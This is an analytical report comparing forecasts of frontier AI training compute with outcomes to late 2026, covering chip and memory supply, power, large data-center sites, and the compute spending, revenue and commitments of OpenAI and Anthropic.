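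Aschenbrenner's projections for training clusters have been accurate so far. Developers were running clusters of 100,000 H100s roughly when he projected. For 2026 he projected a cluster with the equivalent of one million H100s, which almost exactly matches Epoch AI's estimate for the finished Abilene site. The site's cost is also within his projected range.

He was less accurate about the revenue that was supposed to encourage this spending. He sketched a scenario in which a large technology company reached $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026, and *situational awareness a two year scorecard* rates AI revenue as meaningfully behind that pace.

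Aschenbrenner's projection has held up to 2026, but this is only modest evidence for its last two steps, to 2028 and 2030. Each step requires ten times as many chips as the one before, and spending rises from tens of billions of dollars to more than a trillion in four years. Aschenbrenner thought AI able to do most human work would probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less.

### The *AI 2027* compute forecast

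Dean used the same three growth factors as the commenter on Nesov's essay. Better chips and higher production together multiply the world's AI computing power by about 2.25 each year, and the leading company's share grows by a factor of 1.5, so the leader's computing power grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

Dean forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, when the leading company would be using 15–20% of it. He expected chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, to limit production until then. After 2027, he expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow annual growth in chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x.

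He then assigned part of the leader's chips to training a series of fictional models:

| Model | Training period | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 1e27 | 50 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 4e27 | 200 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 2e28 | 1,000 |

The projection for Agent-2 assumes that the world has an average of 38 million H100-equivalents during the training period. The leading developer uses 14% of them and puts 36% of its share into training, or about 1.9 million. Over a year at 30% utilization, these would perform 1.8e28 FLOP. Two more rounds of training on the same model would bring the total to about 4e28 FLOP by December 2027, or 2,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

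Dean's forecast has been accurate on the number of chips but has done badly on the size of training runs. He expected 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's count of about 20 million. OpenAI had 2 to 3 million, which is, if anything, more than he forecast for the leading company. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, judged that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. It stressed that this judgment was extremely uncertain because companies disclose so little.

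Astra's training compute is estimated at 40 to 50 times GPT-4's, about the same as Agent-0's. Dean projected that Agent-0 would finish training in May 2025, about 16 months before Astra's release. If OpenAI trained Astra in FP8, its compute could be twice as high, but that would still be only half of Agent-1's.

The error seems to be in the share of a company's computing power that goes to one model. Astra's 100,000 Blackwells are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or roughly a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Dean had assumed that Agent-1 would use 40% of its company's computing power, and for eight months rather than three or four. He called his section on how companies use their chips a best guess, and considered his estimates of chip production and ownership better informed.

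### Nesov's later revisions

In his essay, Nesov projected a 2028 system of 1.5e22 FLOP/s, which would need about 5 GW. By the end of 2025, he expected training systems of only 2 GW in 2028 and the 5 GW system around 2030. If the larger system arrives then, annual growth in peak speed will fall from 3.55x to about 1.9x after 2026.

This is the first of two slowdowns he expects. The second would come once spending stops rising, some time after 2028 to 2030. Nobody can confirm the first yet because it depends on what happens in 2028. But the gap between his original system and Meta's Hyperion, the largest site Epoch AI expects at the start of that year, also suggests a slowdown.

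Nesov also wrote that models by 2031 could have 200 to 400 times the compute of the best models deployed when he was writing, which he took to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Neither company has published its model's training compute, so converting this to multiples of GPT-4 requires an assumption. Nesov guessed that pretraining each model took 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, about what 100,000 H100s could supply.

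| Compute of the deployed models | 200 times that | 400 times that |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times GPT-4 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 15 times GPT-4 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 25 times GPT-4 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The range of 2,000 to 10,000 matches the total growth Nesov gives for 2022 to 2030. He gets the low end if developers still have no 5 GW system in 2030 and must train their largest models in BF16. The high end includes a switch to NVFP4, an Nvidia format that uses 4 bits per number.

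The number of chips in 2030 doesn't depend on how Google trained Gemini 3 Pro. If that model took more compute than Nesov guessed, the growth from it to the models of 2031 would be smaller, but those models would still use the same multiple of GPT-4's compute. It is therefore more reliable to start from the hardware. The 5 GW system gives 2,500 times GPT-4's compute, as in his original projection, but later, unless the developer uses lower precision, a longer run or more chips.

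Nesov calls 200 to 400 the more optimistic projection and elsewhere starts the range at 100. He thinks a collapse in AI investment could reduce training compute by up to a factor of three, which would leave about 700 to 3,300 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the projections use the same run length and number format. Epoch AI's 2024 report and Nesov's revision both include a 5 GW site around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that this site could deliver 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, using FP8 and a run of more than 300 days. Shortening the run to 100 days reduces this to 3,500 times, and switching to BF16 halves it to about 1,750. Nesov gets 2,500 from a BF16 run of similar length, which is a small difference for estimates of chips that don't exist yet.

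Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both project 2e29 FLOP in 2030, but Aschenbrenner's projection requires 100 GW and Epoch AI's only 6 GW. Aschenbrenner allows 1 kW for every H100e and assumes almost no improvement in efficiency, while Epoch AI expects chips to become four times as efficient. Epoch AI also needs only about 16 million H100e, because it counts FP8 operations and lets the run last six months in that calculation. If 100 GW is impossible by 2030, that is a good reason to reject Aschenbrenner's last cluster, but not Epoch AI's run.

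The projections also estimate different things. Epoch AI's 2024 figure is the largest training run that suppliers could support if a developer were willing to pay for it. *AI in 2030* projects what will happen if the trend continues, and Nesov estimates what companies will be able to fund. A run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute could therefore be feasible in 2030 even if the largest actual run is a quarter of that size.

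Dean's figures are high for their dates because he starts from a company's whole fleet and gives a large part of it to a single model for most of a year. However, he counts operations in FP16, which runs at the same speed as BF16, and this makes his figures lower than they would be in FP8. He notes that Agent-2's 2e28 operations would be 4e28 in FP8. An FP8 projection such as Epoch AI's from 2024 should therefore be compared with the 4e28 figure, which is 2,000 times GPT-4's training compute, in March 2027.

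### What can be checked by December 2026

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dean: world's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million |
| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100e | About 1 million at Abilene, once complete |
| Dean: largest run by February 2026 | 200 times GPT-4 | 25 times (Grok 4) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 trend: September 2026 | 45 times GPT-4 | 40–50 times (Astra) |
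| Epoch AI, 2025 trend: September 2026 | 125–165 times GPT-4 | 40–50 times (Astra) |

Epoch AI published no figure for 2026, so the last two predictions extrapolate from its growth rates. The 2024 trend starts from 5e25 FLOP, the compute used in the largest known training run in mid-2024, and grows fourfold a year. The 2025 trend starts from Grok 4 and grows 4 to 5 times a year. Grok 4 was well above the earlier trend, so projecting from it gives a much higher figure for 2026, which shows that a single unusually large model can change this kind of forecast by a factor of three.

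The outcomes for training runs are far less certain than those for chips, because the Grok 4 and Astra figures are outside estimates. Nesov expected the next big increase in pretraining to come from Google and Anthropic in late 2026 or early 2027. That will be hard to check unless the companies publish figures.

If Astra, at about 45 times GPT-4's training compute, was the largest run of September 2026, the projections for 2030 imply different growth rates. Reaching 2,500 times GPT-4 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 2.5 times a year. Reaching 5,000 times would take about 3.0 times a year, and 10,000 times would take about 3.5. A developer that moved from BF16 to FP8 and extended its runs to six months could reach 10,000 times with growth of only about 2.6 times a year from more and better chips. It could also increase its training compute quickly at first by using more of the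 chips it already has, since Astra used about a quarter of Abilene's planned total.

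## Chips, power and data-center sites

Once a developer is using all its chips, a larger training run needs new ones. Each new chip has to pass through several factories and then reach a data center with enough electricity to run it. The slowest of these steps limits how fast the whole industry can grow. In 2024 the slowest step was packaging. Now it is memory, and next it could be processor wafers or electricity.

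### Making the chips

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A factory, or "fab", makes many processors at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Packaging then joins the processor to the memory. The leading chips use a packaging method called CoWoS, which places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

Very few companies make the main components of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers and also does the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, so an order takes only a few months if the factories have spare capacity.

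A shortage of packaging capacity limited the supply of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC then raised its capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025, and the shortage eased.

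High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tighter limit during 2025. US export controls had just closed off the Chinese market for HBM, which freed some supply, but growing American demand absorbed it. Newer chips also have much more memory. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB on the older H200. Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast as the H200, so each gigabyte of HBM supports only about a fifth more computing than before, and better chips have done little to relieve the shortage.

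By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using almost all the HBM in the world, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. The designers' spending on components rose by $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase.

Processor wafers have been easier to get. In 2025, the four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. The rest of the wafers went into phones, PCs and other products, so a designer that needed more could outbid a phone maker.

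That option won't last, because if AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year and total output stayed flat, AI would need all of them by the end of 2028. Output will grow, which pushes the date back, but phone makers won't give up all their wafers. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's Rubin moves to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Dean forecast the same order of shortages for *AI 2027*.

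China is an example of how much a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can hold back a chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

### How fast world supply is growing

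Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when the first H100s arrived. Its earlier estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes the 2023 surge.

The packaging figures give a rough check on the newer rate. CoWoS capacity grew by a factor of almost 1.9 during 2025. Multiplying that by 1.35, Dean's figure for the yearly gain in computing speed per unit of silicon area, gives 2.5.

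Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026. By contrast, shipments of Google's TPUs through its supply partner Broadcom doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

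Suppose sales keep growing 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's estimates of how quickly the world's stock grew in 2025 imply that 11 to 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of that year were sold during it. Starting from 12 million:

| Year | Sold during the year (H100e) | Total sold by year end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 30 million | 50 million |
| 2027 | 75 million | 125 million |
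| 2028 | 190 million | 310 million |

On this path, the total would pass 385 million early in 2029, nearly two years before the date implied by Epoch AI's 2024 median. But the electricity needed for 2028 looks very hard to supply. Epoch AI's projection for Meta's Hyperion site implies about 390 watts per H100e. At that rate, the chips sold in 2028 would need 74 GW. In 2024, Epoch AI thought all US data centers, including those not used for AI, might have 90 GW by 2030. Even at half Hyperion's power per H100e, that year's chips would need 37 GW. Growth of 2.5 times a year seems possible through 2027 but doubtful after that.

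Chips also take time to go into operation after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one or two quarters. Supply is growing so fast that even this short delay leaves a large share of the world's chips unused. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

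### Powering them

Chips use only about half of a data center's electricity. The rest goes to other server parts, the network and cooling. A site's IT power is the power its computing equipment can draw. Its facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, and is usually 20–50% higher. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

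Local grids often can't supply a large new site quickly, so developers arrange their own generation. xAI installed gas turbines for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis just across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Meta plans to power Hyperion, in Louisiana, with ten natural gas plants, The Next Web reports. These arrangements take more effort than a grid connection, but a year's delay can leave tens of billions of dollars of chips idle while newer ones come to market.

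Since mid-2024, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months and the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Power has therefore grown 2.3 times a year and computing capacity 3.3 times, so computing per watt has improved about 1.4 times a year. Better chips have considerably reduced the amount of construction needed, but most of the growth in capacity has still required more electricity.

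### The largest sites

In August 2024, the largest single site had about 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The record passed 300,000 in mid-2025. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million in mid-2026 and nearly 1.5 million in late November 2026.

The last column below shows the largest training run each site could support in three and a half months if one developer ran every chip in BF16 at 40% utilization.

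| Site | Date | H100e | IT power | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1.48 million | 1,246 MW | 270 |
| Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 1.02 million | 824 MW | 190 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | November 2026 | 0.82 million | 1,037 MW | 150 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | November 2026 | 0.77 million | 676 MW | 140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | November 2026 | 0.77 million | 636 MW | 140 |
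| Hyperion (Meta) | Early 2028, projected | 4.14 million | 1,632 MW | 760 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips perform less computation per watt than Blackwells. Ranking sites by gigawatts can therefore be a poor guide to how large a training run each can support.

No developer is likely to get all of Colossus 2, because SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them for training.

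In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a Google site called Goodnight would reach 2 million H100e and one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million. Hyperion would follow with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The computing capacity of the largest site would then have grown about 2.2 times a year from Colossus 2 in mid-2026 to Hyperion, well below the 3.3 times a year of the past two years.

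These projections change often. At the end of October, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e (*AI data centers updates*). In September, it raised its projection for Hyperion to 4.1 million, at a cost of $61.8 billion (*Meta Hyperion*), but in 2025 it had expected 5 million. Even for record-holding sites that already exist, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.3 about one time in five.

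Even at its final size, Hyperion may not be the largest site of 2028 either. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will have 2,263 MW by the second quarter of that year. If Microsoft keeps the chips it is now installing there and fills the rest of the site with chips as efficient as Hyperion's, the site would have nearly 5 million H100e, enough for a training run with about 900 times GPT-4's compute. Both sites fit Nesov's revised projection of 2 GW training systems in 2028 and are far smaller than the 5 GW system he first expected that year.

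### What Hyperion could train

Epoch AI's 8-bit count of H100e assumes 1,979e12 FLOP/s for an H100. (Nvidia advertises twice that, but only for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers.) The BF16 speed is half that, about 1e15 FLOP/s. With the June estimate of 3.7 million H100e:

- 3.7 million × 1e15 FLOP/s = 3.7e21 FLOP/s at peak
- 3.7e21 × 40% = 1.5e21 FLOP/s in practice
- 1.5e21 × 9.2 million seconds (three and a half months) = about 1.4e28 FLOP

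That is about 700 times GPT-4's training compute. Meta could finish such a run around the middle of 2028 if it completed the site on time and used the whole site to train one model.

Halving the FP8 speed gives the right BF16 speed for H100s and Blackwells, but may give too high a figure for Hyperion. Hyperion's projected 390 watts per H100-equivalent is less than half of Abilene's 810, which suggests that Epoch AI expects Meta to install Rubins or similar chips. By Nesov's figures, a Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so halving its FP8 speed would overstate its speed in BF16 training by a factor of 2.2.

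| Number format and chips | Multiple of GPT-4 with 3.7 million H100e | With 4.1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, at half the FP8 speed | 700 | 760 |
| FP8 | 1,350 | 1,500 |
| BF16, if all the chips are Rubins | 310 | 340 |

Epoch AI's estimates imply a site cost of about $31,000 per H100e at Abilene and $15,000 at Hyperion, so computing in FP8 would cost about half as much at Hyperion as at Abilene. With Rubins, the cost of BF16 computing would hardly fall. A developer that can train well in FP8 will therefore get far more from the sites of 2028 than one that can't.

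### Longer lead times

Lead time is the delay between planning a project and putting it to use. It grows as a developer's spending on compute grows, because larger projects require slower kinds of construction. Epoch AI gave these estimates in 2025:

| What the developer needs | Total compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
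| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a fab takes about two years, mostly because ASML, the main equipment supplier, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver the equipment. The fab then has to install it and get good yields. A new fab also has to be built, and permitting may add years.

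From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, and argued that growth would slow as a result. Investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they won't pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and decide on the next after seeing what it earns. If each round takes longer to build than the last, investors wait longer for results and spending grows more slowly.

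OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the value of that compute was growing 2.2 times a year. That trend would give it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI put the date at about 2035, which lowers average spending growth to about 1.5 times a year. One extra year for each tenfold increase would explain only about two of the five years' delay. Epoch AI gets the rest by letting the delays accumulate.

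The argument depends on investors waiting for results, and so far they mostly haven't. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Customers are offering to finance SK Hynix's production lines years before they know what the chips will earn. Epoch AI acknowledged that better forecasts of a model's value could also let investors commit earlier.

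Construction has also been faster than expected. xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) later found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. When Epoch AI made the lead-time argument, it cited late 2029 or 2030 as Hyperion's expected completion date, but it now projects that the site will have more than 1.6 GW of IT power in early 2028.

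None of this shows that fabs can expand as quickly. Most of the recent growth has come from steps near the bottom of the chain, such as buildings and packaging, and from AI companies taking wafers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The argument is therefore more convincing for growth after 2028, when AI may need so many advanced wafers that only new fabs can supply them. Epoch AI estimates that a fab starting work in early 2029 would need a commitment in 2024 or 2025, so decisions already made will largely determine how many wafers are available then.

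### Training across several sites

A BF16 training run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would need about 5.4 million H100-equivalents running for three and a half months at 40% utilization. That is more chips than Epoch AI expects any single site to have in early 2028, but a developer could still attempt the run by linking sites.

How much a company gains from training across several sites depends on where its chips are. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio would reach about 1 million H100e. Adding these to Hyperion's 4.1 million would raise the largest possible run from 760 to about 900 times GPT-4's training compute, after allowing 5% for delays between the sites. The gain is small because most of the chips would already be at Hyperion.

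Google has more to gain from training across sites because it has many medium-sized ones, none of them among the five largest. By mid-2026, its Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster sites in Ohio had about 520,000 H100e in total, of which the largest site had 220,000. Together they could support a run with about 95 times GPT-4's training compute, compared with 40 times for the largest site alone. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* gives Google's clusters around Columbus and Omaha as examples of the growing interest in training across campuses, and OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* calls Google the master of the technique.

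Connecting distant sites is probably easier than having them all free at the same time. Epoch AI's analysis of a 10 GW training run found that fiber between the sites would cost a tiny fraction of what the chips cost. A site that is serving customers can't join a run without moving that work elsewhere, and its owner may have leased part of it to another company.

Mixing chip types also makes it harder to train one model across several sites. A slower site delays the others at every batch unless it gets less of the work. This would be a particular problem for Anthropic, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips in Indiana, Nvidia's in Memphis, and Google's TPUs elsewhere. These chips differ in speed, memory and software. A developer with 5 million H100e of mixed chips may not be able to train as large a model as one with 5 million H100e of a single type.

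Linking sites eases the power problem, since several 1 GW connections are easier to find than one of 5 GW. This matters most for training runs with at least 2,500 times GPT-4's compute, which forecasters expect around 2030. In BF16, a run at 2,500 times would need about 14 million H100 equivalents, or three to four data centers the size of Hyperion.

### The limit on one developer's share

Developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute, and that OpenAI alone had 10–15%.

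Epoch AI's direct estimate for OpenAI is about 1.7 million H100e, based on the 1.9 GW of data-center capacity that OpenAI disclosed. Applying OpenAI's share to all chips sold gives 2 to 3 million, but this is a worse estimate because many of those chips were not running yet. The direct estimate leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add 25%.

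Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips and Meta about a tenth, but both also use them for other work, such as choosing which posts and ads to show, and Google rents many out. The five best-supplied developers, including the AI labs at Google and Meta, probably had less than half of the world's total.

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025. If it kept doing so from a share of 12.5%, its share would depend heavily on how quickly the world's stock grew:

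| End of year | World grows 3x a year | World grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2027 | 22% | 32% |
| 2028 | 30% | 51% |
| 2030 | 53% | More than exists |

OpenAI could not reach the higher shares if Anthropic tried to grow at the same rate. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and the world total triples each year. Their combined share would be about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year instead, their share would pass 80% in three years.

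Developers can get more chips for a while by outbidding others. They mostly rent, and Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Owners will often lease to whoever pays most. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. But competition for the same chips raises prices, and the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30% in 2026.

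OpenAI already seems to be planning for somewhat slower growth. It has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from about 3-fold a year before. Chips' computing per watt is improving 1.4-fold a year, so OpenAI's computing power would grow about 3.5-fold a year, and it would still gain share.

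Once a developer's share of the world's AI chips stops rising, its fleet can grow only as fast as the world's. To sustain fourfold annual growth, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A training run could still grow faster than the developer's fleet for a time if the developer gave it a larger share of the chips. Astra's reported chips were equivalent to about 15% of the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By September 2026 the fleet was much larger, so the share was lower. Using half the fleet for one run would multiply that run's compute several times, but it would take chips from research and from customers.

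## Revenue and borrowing as limits on spending

The training system that Nesov projects for 2028 would cost $140 billion, about twice Anthropic's current annual revenue. But developers mostly rent their chips, paying each year for hardware that another company has bought. Whether money limits training compute therefore depends on whether developers' revenue can cover the rent and whether other companies will finance the purchase.

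### Renting instead of buying

Under a cloud contract, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft buys the chips, runs them in its data centers and charges the developer for using them. Under an equipment lease, another company buys the chips and rents them to the developer for a fixed period, often five years, and the developer arranges a data center separately. The developer can fund these payments with revenue, share sales or borrowing.

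The chips' owner wants to be sure of getting its money back, so many of these contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the developer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic has to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) quotes a draft prospectus, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic says it "must pay Google the difference" if it spends less.

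Other contracts are much easier to end. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but from early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice. They started in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison, 2026). They will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity.

Anthropic rents its compute, so it owns very little. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute, but Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found only $482 million of capital expenditure. However, Anthropic now plans to buy the chips and other equipment for some data centers that other companies operate. This equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of those data centers.

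### The yearly cost of a $140 billion system

If a developer writes off $140 billion evenly over five years, the system costs $28 billion a year. Five years is a reasonable life for the chips, though the buildings last longer. Interest adds to this. If the developer borrows the full price and repays it in equal yearly amounts, each payment is

price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 5.75%, the rate on most of a recent loan for Anthropic's chips, the payment is $33 billion a year. At 8.5%, it is $35.5 billion.

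The system also needs electricity and maintenance. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026) puts the operating cost of a 1 GW data center at $0.9 billion a year, so a 5 GW system would need about $4.5 billion. With interest at 5.75%, the total is about $37.5 billion a year. A cloud company would charge more to make a profit.

| Share of revenue spent on the system | Revenue needed for $28 billion a year | Revenue needed for $37.5 billion a year |
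|---|---|---|
| 20% | $140 billion | $190 billion |
| 30% | $93 billion | $125 billion |
| 40% | $70 billion | $94 billion |
| 50% | $56 billion | $75 billion |

In the 20% row, a developer spends 60% of its revenue on compute and a third of that on this system. In the 30% row, the system takes half of the compute budget. The 50% row leaves very little compute for anything else.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. To reach $190 billion a year by the end of 2028, it would have to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The cost could easily be higher, because Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW takes $38 billion of upfront spending, or $190 billion for 5 GW. That would raise the yearly cost to $49 billion and the required growth to a factor of about 1.7 a year. Both rates are far below Anthropic's growth so far.

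The $770 billion system on Nesov's trend for 2030 would cost about $200 billion a year, so a developer spending 20% of its revenue on it would need $1 trillion in annual revenue. To reach that, Anthropic would have to nearly double its revenue every year until the end of 2030.

These calculations count only what the system costs, not what it could earn. A training run of three and a half months uses the system for 29% of a year, and the developer could use it to serve customers for the rest. The system costs about $26.5 billion over those remaining months, so it would pay for itself if customers paid about $1.40 for every dollar of computing used to serve them.

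Anthropic currently earns much more than that. By Tom's Hardware's figures, it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, so it earned nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent serving them. A much larger system probably wouldn't earn as much per dollar. Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve, and a developer with a lot of new capacity might have to cut prices to fill it. The developer would also want to use the system for research some of the time. But seven dollars is so far above $1.40 that the system looks affordable for a developer that can keep it in use between training runs.

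### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it was $105 billion, with OpenAI at just over $40 billion and Anthropic at $65 billion.

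The $65 billion figure for Anthropic came from press reports, but the company's accounts now support it. The $68 billion a year is four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. There is no similar check on OpenAI, which has postponed its stock-market listing to 2027.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenqueue figures aren't quite comparable. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon or another cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue. OpenAI counts only its share of such sales, which was 20% before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic also pays for the computing used in these sales, so both its revenue and its compute spending are inflated relative to OpenAI's.

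Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 2.4 between the first and second quarters of 2026, then by a factor of 1.5 between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If the slower rate lasted a year, revenue would still grow by a factor of more than four.

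The compute figures for 2025 below come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, so the nine-month total was about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
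|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.73 |

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since. Investors paid for much of it until 2026, but revenue now covers the whole compute bill and most other costs. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter was due entirely to a $2 billion noncash charge for a donation-matching program.

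OpenAI is probably still spending more on compute than it earns. Its revenue run rate was roughly $21 billion at the start of 2026 and passed $40 billion in August, so full-year revenue will probably be below the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute.

Press reports have been a decent guide to compute spending, at least for Anthropic. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimated from reports in The Information that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. The actual figure was $7.33 billion, so the estimate was 7% too low.

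### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, The Standard reports. The rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Totals in earlier news stories ranged from $518 billion to about $800 billion, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because reporters counted different ones.

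Even the latest total leaves out the $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on more of Google's chips and over $20 billion on AMD's, because those agreements have no fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

The payments due in the next twelve months slightly exceed a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. From then until the end of 2030, they average about $116 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing today, Anthropic couldn't cover these payments from it for long.

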